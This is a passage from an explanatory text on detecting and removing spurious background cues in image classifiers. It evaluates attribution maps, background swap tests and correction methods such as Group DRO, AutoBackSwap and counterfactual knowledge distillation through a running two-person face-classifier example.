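With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are. The two-weight model has the same problem. With arbitrary weights of 0.2 and −0.2, gradient times input assigns 0.2 to Anna's face and −0.6 to the wall. The background share, which ignores signs, is then 75 percent even though the model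 has learned nothing, not far below the trained model's 90 percent.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome depends on the pictures used. Its test pictures each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. So failing the original check doesn't prove a method useless on every task, and a method that passes can still produce maps that depend on the weights but are wrong about the wall's influence. Still, the check takes little compute, and a developer about to act on a background share should also compute that share for a randomised copy of the network.

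### Cues the user doesn't know about

The most direct way to test explanations is to plant a cue, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added either a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class.

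To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They kept models for which more than 85 percent of the pictures switched, and compared them with normal models for which less than 10 percent switched with every cue.

They then compared maps from four methods: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical maps. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods and three sets of pictures.

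| What they compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Map of a model that relies on the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Maps of that model and a normal one, on pictures without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Maps of that model and a normal one, on pictures with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they mostly failed to show the blur, even though the models demonstrably depended on it. The blur is more worrying for face classifiers. If Anna's phone has a portrait mode that blurs the background and Ben's doesn't, the blur separates their photos perfectly, and a map may not show it.

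False alarms were also common. On the dog photographs, maps from normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the tag, while maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88. A developer who saw the tag lit up on a map could hardly have known which kind of model had produced it.

The second row of the table represents a developer who doesn't know about the cue and looks only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. The results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps never exceeded 0.42, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map that looks slightly odd doesn't suggest what to search for.

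Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but not the blur. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. It returned training pictures with the cue as long as the user had chosen a test picture that contained it.

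In a user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some were told about possible spurious cues. All rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Cue-reliant model, not told | Cue-reliant model, told |
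|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps made people a little more hesitant about the bad model, but not enough to reject it. Only those who had TCAV and knew about possible cues rejected it. The husky study had a better result, but snow is easy to name, and its students also saw two mistakes that clearly suggested snow was the cue.

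### A wall that carries no information

Even a perfectly faithful map can highlight a wall that doesn't help to predict the label by itself. Suppose Anna and Ben take turns in front of the same grey wall, in a room that is sometimes bright and sometimes dim. Anna's skin reflects slightly more light than Ben's. Let the signal be +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and the room light +1 or −1, independently of who is sitting there. Then

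face brightness = signal + room light

wall brightness = room light

and the best model subtracts the wall from the face, which leaves exactly the signal.

| Person and room | Face | Wall | Face − wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna, dim | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben, bright | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben, dim | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model given only the wall is right half the time, which is chance. One given only the face is right 75 percent of the time, because a brightness of 0 could belong to either person. A model given both is always right. Statisticians call the wall a suppressor variable because it isn't associated with the label but improves the prediction by removing a disturbance from a variable that is.

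Gradient times input assigns 2 to the face and −1 to the wall for Anna in the bright room. In the dim room it assigns 0 to the face and 1 to the wall, so the background share is 100 percent. A developer seeing that map would probably discard a model that makes no mistakes in this room. Training the model to ignore the wall would lower its accuracy to 75 percent.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use essentially this example and name lighting as a likely suppressor in photographs. They list methods known to assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and LIME. They also list pixel flipping, a relative of the deletion test, so a test of faithfulness wouldn't expose the problem. The map is right about the computation, since the model does subtract the wall, but it would be a mistake to infer that the wall predicts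 who is in the picture.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the effect to collider bias. Face brightness depends on both the person and the light, so once the face's brightness is known, the wall's brightness helps identify the person. If the face has a brightness of 0, a bright wall means Ben and a dim one means Anna. The obvious remedy is to test whether the wall alone predicts the label, as Shamir did with blank patches. A classifier trained on patches of this grey wall would score 50 percent, while one trained on Anna's blue wall and Ben's beige one would score 100. However, *cc-Shapley* notes that testing features one at a time misses those that are informative only in combination.

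Whether the subtraction is harmless depends on what changes in the room. If the light changes, the face and the wall change together and the result stays the same. If someone paints the wall black, the model subtracts the wrong amount and may call Ben "Anna". Like a shortcut, a suppressor can therefore cause errors after a distribution shift, but these errors have a different cause and need a different repair.

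### Bright and conspicuous regions

A region may also receive attribution just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained one group of networks on a set in which 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, a second on a set in which half of each had it, and a third on pictures without it. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut. It did so, and its AUC fell from 92 percent on pictures like its training set to 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

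The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. With five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when a test picture had the watermark, and about the average when it didn't. This was true of all three groups, even the networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in attribution, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly spread in training explained 2 to 3 percent.

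Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that darker pixels had higher numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did about as well as before. But one version of LRP and a relative of integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without the watermark, while the other version of LRP still gave it more.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one training set, half the animal pictures were darker and half the vehicle pictures lighter. The AUC of networks trained on this set fell from 97 percent to 64 percent when lightness no longer matched the label. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to lightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, not on what the network had learned from lightness. Similarly, Ben's beige wall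 could get a larger background share than Anna's dark blue one just because it is brighter.

These experiments are strong evidence against treating a bright spot on a map as proof of a shortcut, but they don't rule out that maps can be useful. They used only one kind of network, with default settings, and didn't test Grad-CAM. The watermark was also a weaker cue than Anna's wall, since one picture in five broke the pattern, and a perfect cue might have left a clearer trace. Finally, the maps contained only absolute values, so the comparison left out the sign, which was the part that reacted to the weights in the 2018 tests.

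### Backgrounds that deserve some attention

If the map is faithful and the background does carry information, relying on the background is a fault only if the third assumption also holds, that the cue will fail in use. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested how well attribution to the background indicates a fault, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. In three of their six data sets, each sign stood in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the other three, the surroundings were random.

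The background usually received slightly more attribution in networks trained on the usual surroundings than in those trained on random ones. For one network, 36.7 percent of the positive attribution fell outside the sign after training on the usual surroundings, compared with 34.1 percent after training on random ones. So about a third of it fell on the background even when the background had been useless for telling signs apart. *Lost in Context* (2024) likewise reports that uninformative backgrounds still receive a non-trivial share of attribution.

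The networks with the higher background share were slightly more accurate on signs in their usual surroundings and usually slightly less accurate on signs in random ones. All of these differences were below a tenth of a percentage point, because the task was so easy that every network scored above 99 percent. The same attribution can therefore go with higher or lower accuracy depending on the test pictures, but these results don't show how much accuracy would drop on a harder task.

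The background share also depended on the set of signs used in training. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network only on triangular signs, the background share on those signs fell from 42 to 34 percent. They suggest that a network that has to tell triangles from circles uses the sign's outline, which is a contrast between the sign and the background. The network for triangles also had far fewer classes to learn, so this may not be the whole explanation. The same could happen with faces, because to recognise the shape of Anna's hair, a classifier has to compare pixels on both sides of its edge, and some of those belong to the wall.

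An attribution map cannot show whether a cue will stay reliable, because that depends on future photographs. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) had the same limit, though it didn't use maps. It hid the objects in ImageNet pictures and found that 32 networks could still identify some of them from the background, which could mean either sensible use of context or a bias in the data.

### Does a map centred on the face clear the classifier?

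Developers also make the opposite inference, that the classifier must be using Anna's face because the map is bright there. This inference is riskier because developers who accept it stop looking for spurious background features.

Attribution maps show only locations, so a reader could mistake the blue tint on Anna's cheek for a facial feature. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives another example, from CelebA. The maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" highlight the same area, although the two classifiers respond to nearly opposite features.

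Their own method, counterfactual alignment, changes the picture instead. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, supplies the code *z*. The program moves *z* in the direction that lowers the classifier's output *f*,

*z*′ = *z* − λ × ∂*f*/∂*z*

and increases λ until the output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The rebuilt picture shows what had to change. The program then gives the same pair of pictures to a second classifier *g* and computes

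relative change = (change in *g*) / (change in *f*)

A value near 1 means the change that lowered *f* lowered *g* about as much, 0 means *g* didn't change, and a negative value means *g* rose. With "pointy nose" as *f* and "big nose" as *g*, the average was −0.86. To test the method on a known fault, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times an "arched eyebrows" classifier to a "smiling" classifier. In their example picture, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

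For Anna, *f* would be the face classifier and *g* a detector of blue walls. The result would depend on the autoencoder, because one trained on faces may be unable to repaint a wall. The program would then change something else, and the wall would seem not to matter. The wall detector can also mislead if it relies on a spurious cue of its own.

A map may also fail to show that a classifier was influenced by the absence of a cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The error was caused by the missing square, which left nothing in that corner to highlight.

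Training-data attribution, which traces a prediction back to the training pictures, revealed the square. For each training picture, the program computes the direction in which the network's weights should move to reduce the loss on that picture. It does the same for the test picture and takes the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine near 1 means that learning from the training picture also reduces the loss on the test picture, while a negative cosine means that it increases that loss.

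In the two-weight model, all sixteen training photographs pull the weights in the direction (1, 3), while a photograph of Anna in front of the beige wall pulls them in the direction (1, −3). The cosine between these directions is (1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/10 = −0.8, with 0.1 from the face and −0.9 from the wall. Every training photograph therefore made this mistake worse because of the wall.

Bacha and George make the same split in a real network by computing how the cosine changes with each pixel of the training picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the pixel map was brightest on the square. The ranking alone is weak evidence that the square mattered, because the square had been added to the sheep pictures in general, but the pixel map points to the square itself. The method needs the training set and the weights, so an outside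 tester couldn't use it.

However, attribution maps can sometimes reveal absent cues. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a similar experiment with a small white marker in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car. On test pictures without the marker, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the empty corner 92 percent of the time, and the peak of the gradient map did so 56 percent of the time. This makes sense if the network treats a missing marker as evidence against "car". The result also suggests that a bright patch on an empty area is worth investigating. The sheep example was a single picture, so it shows that a map can miss an absent cue but doesn't show how often this happens.

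An attribution map is also a poor measure of how strongly a classifier depends on a cue. Hinns and Martens added a watermark to a growing share of the zebra pictures in a set of zebras and horses. As that share rose beyond a quarter, the watermark's rank among the picture's regions improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy lost when the watermark was missing grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar degree in models that differed widely in their sensitivity to noise on the object. Two classifiers with equally face-centred maps may therefore perform very differently in a new room.

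### The background swap test

To find out whether the wall affects the prediction, a developer can change the wall. For Anna and Ben, a background swap test goes like this:

1. Take photographs that the classifier labels correctly, from as many sessions as possible.
2. Cut out the person with a mask and inspect the edge, especially around the hair.
3. Photograph each wall with nobody in front of it.
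4. Paste each person onto a fresh picture of their own wall. This is the control.
5. Paste the same cut-out onto the other person's wall, and onto a wall that neither has used.
6. Run the classifier on all versions and compare labels and scores.

Suppose the classifier is right on all 20 originals, 19 of the 20 controls and 4 of the 20 swapped pictures. Editing accounts for the one error among the controls, and the other wall accounts for the 15 additional errors among the swapped pictures. If we had compared the swapped pictures with the originals, we would have attributed all 16 errors to the wall. Cohen and colleagues take the same precaution when they compare an altered picture with the autoencoder's rebuilt version instead of the original photograph. The scores are useful too. In the two-weight model, the wall accounts for half of the drop in Anna's score.

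The test doesn't require a faithful map, and it works for blur and other cues that maps tend to miss, as long as the swap changes them. It also measures something different from showing the classifier an empty wall, because a classifier can recognise Anna's wall and still rely on her face when the two disagree. Xiao and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but also better at classifying images with misleading backgrounds.

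A background swap can't show whether the wall will keep matching the label once the classifier is in use, and a classifier that passes the test may still depend on the room in other ways. The cut-out of Anna's face keeps the blue tint on her cheek and the camera's noise pattern. A classifier that uses either could label every swapped picture correctly and still fail when Anna moves to another office.

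Suppressors cause the opposite problem. In the example with the grey wall, Anna in the dim room has a face brightness of 0 and a wall brightness of −1. Pasting in the wall from the bright room changes the score from 1 to −1, and the model labels her "Ben". Turning on the light in a real room wouldn't cause this error, because it would brighten her face as well. The direction of the errors helps to tell the two cases apart. With a shortcut, the label follows the wall's usual owner, while with this suppressor it follows the mismatch in brightness, regardless of whose wall it is.

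Editing can spoil the test in less obvious ways. A rim of blue pixels left around Anna's hair keeps part of the old cue in the picture, so the classifier may seem less dependent on the wall than it is. A mask that cuts off her curls removes part of the person and makes the errors look worse. If the pasted wall is sharper or noisier than the face, the classifier may react to that difference, and the control will reveal this only if its wall differs from the face in the same way. Image generators may redraw the face along with the room, but pasting the original face pixels back in prevents most of that.

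The best way to check the editing is to have Anna and Ben swap places and photograph them again. The new photographs show the new room's light on their faces, which the pasted pictures lack. If the classifier fails on the pasted pictures but not on the new photographs, the likely cause is the editing or a suppressor. If it fails only on the new photographs, the developer should look at the light on their faces and at whatever else changed that day.

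## Removing the cue and checking that it is gone

The most direct remedy for Anna and Ben's classifier is to photograph each of them in front of both walls equally often, so that the wall no longer predicts who is in the picture. In the two-weight model, Anna's photographs with the blue wall then raise the wall's weight, and Ben's lower it by the same amount. Photographs with the beige wall have the reverse effect. These effects cancel, so training changes only the face's weight.

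The rooms differ in more than their walls, so both people should be photographed in every session with the same phone. Two sessions in each room, with five pictures of each person per session, would give forty photographs. Spreading the sessions over several weeks also varies their hair and clothes. A single photograph of Anna in front of the beige wall would be much less useful, because a network can memorise it.

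The developer can't always take new photographs, because they may have downloaded the pictures, or Ben may have left the company. The remaining options are to edit the existing pictures or to change the training.

### Cropping, masking and replacing the background

Cropping to the face removes most of the wall but not the light on the skin. The value of a pixel on Anna's cheek is roughly the amount of a colour in the light multiplied by how strongly her skin reflects that colour, and a crop changes neither. Suppose the crop removes the wall completely but leaves a tint with a strength of 1, the same as the face feature. At a margin of 1, training gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The face now supplies half of the score instead of a tenth. But in Ben's room the tint changes sign, so Anna's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the classifier can only guess. The kinship data sets had this problem even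 though their makers had cropped the faces.

Traces of the camera and the file format also survive a crop. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that camera and processing settings are easy to recover from the features of pretrained vision models. These settings can help or harm a prediction, depending on how they correlate with the label.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested where this sensitivity comes from. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often the class's training pictures were recompressed with it. As this link grew stronger, the network became better at recognising JPEG settings and worse at classifying the original test pictures. Its accuracy rose on test pictures compressed according to the same rule, so testing on a random split of the recompressed pictures would have hidden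 the decline. JPEG compression works on small blocks throughout a picture, so a crop of Anna's face would carry its traces too.

Random changes to the training pictures can weaken these cues. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring reduced sensitivity to file processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both. Blur probably also makes faces harder to classify, since it removes fine details that distinguish people.

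Masking replaces everything outside the person with a plain colour. The developer then has to mask every new photograph too, and errors in the mask can cause errors in the label. Using a plain fill only in training can reduce performance. *CAMEO* (2026) trained classifiers for skin conditions on pictures that kept the lesion but had the skin around it repainted. Performance collapsed with a single flat colour, which the paper attributes to a new shortcut. Realistic skin textures worked better, scoring 0.810 on a test with swapped backgrounds, compared with 0.792 for altering only the lesion.

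The same concern applies to testing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) mainly replaces backgrounds with other real ones, and uses a uniform fill only as an extra check because the fill looks less natural.

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg added two kinds of edited image to the training set. The first kind keeps the object and its label but changes the background. The second erases the object and fills the gap to match the surroundings, and they trained the network not to give these images the original label. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 76.1 percent accuracy for birds against mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy rose to 80.7 percent with added images of birds on random noise, 85.6 percent with added images that had the bird erased, and 89.6 percent with both.

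Using both lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds from 98.4 to 94.8 percent. The two-weight model illustrates a possible reason. With only two labels, an empty blue wall labeled "not Anna" becomes an example of Ben. The smallest weights that fit both the portraits and the empty walls with a margin of 1 are 2 for the face and −1/3 for the wall, so the wall now counts slightly against the person who usually sits in front of it.

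### Giving counterexamples more weight

If the training set already contains a few counterexamples, the developer can make them count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sorts the photographs by label and background, which gives four groups for Anna and Ben. It then minimises the loss of the worst group:

max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) × Σ loss of the photographs in *g*

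where *n*_g is the number of photographs in the group. In practice, as Delzer and Bender explain, the usual version trains on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses. If one counterexample among sixteen photographs gets half of the total weight, the first step in the two-weight model changes only the face's weight. A larger network may still memorise that photograph, so Group DRO needs strong limits on the size of the weights.

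Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network as usual, then retrains only its last layer on a set with the same number of pictures from each group, ideally pictures the network hasn't seen before. This assumes that the network has already learned to recognise faces but gives that information too little weight in its answer. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so with only one picture of Anna in front of the beige wall and one of Ben in front of the blue, the set would contain just four photographs.

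Neither method can help with the original twenty photographs, because two of the four groups are empty.

### AutoBackSwap

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* proposes a way to manufacture the missing counterexamples. The method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. **Separate the object from the background.** A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a 16 by 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. A small network learns from these to mark the rest of the training set.
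2. **Complete the backgrounds.** A generative network fills the hole that each object leaves.
3. **Recombine them.** The program rotates, resizes and shifts each object at random and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The classifier trains on the results.

For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours. The researchers trained classifiers on the full set of 4,795 pictures and on the same set without its 240 counterexamples. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the lowest-scoring of the four combinations of bird and background.

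| Method | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary training with heavy random changes | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Method of Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7 | 92.2 |

AutoBackSwap hardly needed the counterexamples, but without them Group DRO and DFR did worse than ordinary training. The heavy random edits (mixing pairs of pictures, pasting patches between them and altering their colours) made the classifiers rely more on the background, which is a reason not to treat random editing as a general solution.

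The Waterbirds result probably overstates how well AutoBackSwap works, because the test pictures also show birds pasted onto backgrounds and so resemble the pictures that the method produces. On Spawrious, whose dogs and backgrounds come from an image generator, AutoBackSwap did best among the trained methods in nine of twelve comparisons. In the easiest setting, however, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9 percent, no better than the 89.1 percent from ordinary training. On a new synthetic set of vehicles, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5 to 87.2 percent, or to 90.1 percent with exact masks.

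The quality of the fill mattered little. Simple fills, such as the picture's average colour, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two percentage points. Masks that cut off the edges of the bird lowered it much more than masks that included too much background. For portraits, this suggests marking a square as "person" if it contains even a few strands of hair, although a rim of blue wall could then be copied along with Anna onto her new background.

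There are only sixteen training photographs, so the developer could cut out both people by hand instead of using the detector. Pasting Anna onto the beige wall and Ben onto the blue one would break the link between wall and label, but it would leave the blue tint on Anna's cheek. The paper states that its method does not address cues entangled with the foreground.

### Penalising attribution outside the face

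Another approach leaves the photographs alone and trains the network to produce a better attribution map. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the loss whenever the output is sensitive to pixels that shouldn't matter:

*L* = −Σₙₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ × ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The index *n* runs over the photographs, *k* over the labels, *i* over the pixel values and *j* over the network's weights θ. The value *y* is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ* is the predicted probability. The mask *A* is 1 where a person has marked a pixel as irrelevant, such as a pixel on the wall. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises gradients on marked pixels, and the third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are similar in size, and they set it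 to 1,000 in most experiments.

A simplified version of the penalty works well on the two-weight model, where the gradient on the background feature is the wall's weight *v*. Training keeps *u*² + *v*² small, and if we add λ*v*² to that sum, the wall's share of the score becomes 9/(10 + λ). This share is 90 percent without the penalty, 50 percent for λ = 8 and 10 percent for λ = 80.

Ross and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network classified 99.6 percent of the training pictures correctly but 55 percent of the test pictures, compared with 96 percent when there were no squares. Adding their method's penalty during training overcame this problem.

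The method needs masks for only some of the pictures. On a set of tiny coloured images, masks for about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the set, were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included examples with masks.

When nobody knows which pixels to mark, a developer can train one network, mark the pixels with its largest gradients, and train a second network that avoids them. Repeating this gives several classifiers that use different cues, and a person can choose among them. For Anna and Ben, the first network might use the wall, and the second might use the face or a lamp.

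### When the map improves more than the classifier

A gradient describes only small changes, so a network can satisfy the penalty without giving up the wall. Suppose the classifier limits the background feature *b* to the range from −1 to 1 before using it:

score = 0.1 × face + 0.9 × limited(*b*)

Anna's blue wall has a *b* of 3, which the classifier reduces to 1, so her score is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. A slightly lighter or darker blue would give the same score, so the gradient on the wall and the penalty are both zero, and a gradient map shows only her face. But in front of the beige wall, her score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the classifier labels her "Ben". Occlusion would reveal that the classifier still relies on the wall, because hiding the wall lowers her score from 1 to 0.1.

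Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how far better maps and better behaviour go together. They pasted small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories onto photographic backgrounds, with 20,000 pictures for training. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top-left corner
- a background category, such as one kind of animal or vehicle, that went with the label
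- a colour cast over the whole picture, including the object

The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of training pictures. In the main test it was random, so it matched the label in 10 percent of pictures. Without any correction, a higher match rate in training raised accuracy on pictures with that same rate and lowered it on pictures where the shortcut was random.

The researchers compared four additions to the usual loss. Let *x* be the image, *m* the object's mask and *h* the attribution map, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1.

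| Name | What the network has to do | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | name the object on a plain background | classification loss on the object alone |
| Uncertainty | give all labels equal probability when the object is covered | distance from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | keep attribution off the background | Σ (1 − *m*) × *h* |
| Alignment | make the map resemble the mask | 1 − cosine similarity of *h* and *m* |

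Sufficiency and Uncertainty use edited pictures, while Invariance and Alignment act directly on the map. The loss for Invariance is exactly the background share.

Augmenting the data raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, with Sufficiency giving the clearest gains. Constraining the attributions produced the more attractive maps, increasing the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Both accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each added loss using accuracy on that same test, which a developer without random-shortcut pictures couldn't do.

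They also tested the networks on the object alone against a plain background and on the shortcut alone, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A positive result means that the network does better with the object. Ordinary networks relied more on the corner square than on the object at every link strength, but backgrounds and colour casts outweighed the object only when the link was strong. Sufficiency shifted networks most reliably towards the object, especially for squares and strongly linked backgrounds. This test somewhat favours Sufficiency, which also trains on pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, but the accuracy gains on ordinary pictures support the same conclusion.

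Sufficiency helped less with the colour cast, which remains on the object after masking, like the tint on Anna's cheek. The attribution constraints were more competitive on this cue, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

A better-looking explanation map is weak evidence that the model has changed, because the training optimised the map itself. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. The constraints improved gradient-based maps more than maps from occlusion or LIME, which would be expected if training had partly adjusted the gradients instead of the model's behaviour.

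Faithfulness scores also didn't establish whether the cue was gone. When backgrounds matched the label 95 percent of the time, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance on the object, but faithfulness scores fell for all six explanation methods. A map can also faithfully show a network's reliance on a shortcut.

Chang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result. On Waterbirds, a strong attribution penalty gave the best agreement between the attribution map and the bird, but accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 72.4 percent, compared with 76.1 percent from ordinary training. A weaker penalty raised that accuracy to 77.6 percent. Penalties did better on wildlife-camera photographs, where a moderate one outperformed each form of picture editing used alone at new locations. Penalties can be useful, but only testing the model's predictions shows whether they have worked.

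### Correcting a classifier with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under conditions closer to those of a small face collection. For most tests they used 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. A rare combination of label and cue had only eight training pictures and two for choosing settings. Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that draw on explanations:

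- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in a layer's features that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and removes that direction from every picture's features.
- **RR-ClArC** keeps the features but penalises the network's sensitivity along that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters each picture until the classifier changes its label. If a person judges that the true label hasn't changed, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

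In a photo of Anna, CFKD might change the wall to beige and leave her face unchanged. The classifier would then label the picture "Ben", and because a person would label it "Anna", the picture would become a counterexample.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and cue. In "Squares", the label is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background, much like a face in front of a wall. In the two CelebA tests, the cue is the strength of an added watermark in one and the person's gender in the other. In all three tests, the cue matched the label in 98 percent of training pictures. "Follicles" contains 1,507 microscope images with a weaker natural cue.

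| Method | Squares | CelebA, smiling | CelebA, blond | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 52.1 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of nine tests. Like AutoBackSwap, it creates counterexamples instead of relying on the few that exist. It failed in one test, on tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts, where it left the average at 75.4 percent while DFR reached 81.8 percent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

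The methods differ in the labelling they need. CFKD made four altered versions of each picture, so a set of 1,000 pictures needs about 4,000 judgements. A second network, trained on balanced data, made these judgements in place of a person. The other four methods need labels showing which pictures contain the cue, and the figures above are based on correct labels. When the researchers tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, they usually had to sort the clusters by hand, and for blond hair they got no usable labels.

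In that test, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suggest that background colour had become correlated with hair colour in their small sample. They hadn't planned this cue and didn't test how much the classifier used it.

DFR did poorly partly because of the test conditions. It retrained the last layer on only 32 pictures, eight per group, and most of the networks had already learned to classify those pictures perfectly. On Follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group, it came second. RR-ClArC could do well but was very sensitive to its settings.

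Choosing those settings was itself difficult, because two pictures per rare group are too few to measure accuracy well. A classifier that is right on 20 percent of mismatched pictures will get two independent ones both right 4 percent of the time. If a developer tries fifty equally bad versions and their results are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one passes. Some counterexamples are therefore more useful for checking a classifier than for training it.

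### A check for Anna and Ben's classifier

Suppose the developer has retrained the classifier on cut-outs of Anna and Ben pasted onto both walls. The following check uses real photographs wherever possible:

1. Photograph both people in the blue room, the beige room and a third room, on days that supplied no training pictures. Use some sessions to choose between remedies and keep the others for the final test.
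2. Run the blank-patch test on the new training set. Accuracy above chance means that a cue remains.
3. Run the old and new classifiers on the same background swaps and on empty walls. A swap should no longer change the new classifier's label, and an empty wall should give probabilities near 50 percent.
4. Run the new classifier on the final sessions and record its accuracy for each person in each room, especially the lowest figure.
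5. Repeat a session with a different lamp and phone, which a background swap can't imitate.
6. Use attribution maps to look for new cues, such as a bright rim where the program pasted the person.

The final test needs many sessions, because a classifier that fails in one session out of four would pass ten independent sessions about 6 percent of the time and twenty about 0.3 percent. If the classifier fails in any session, the developer should find out what changed in that session, add pictures that vary it, and repeat the final test with sessions not used in the correction.
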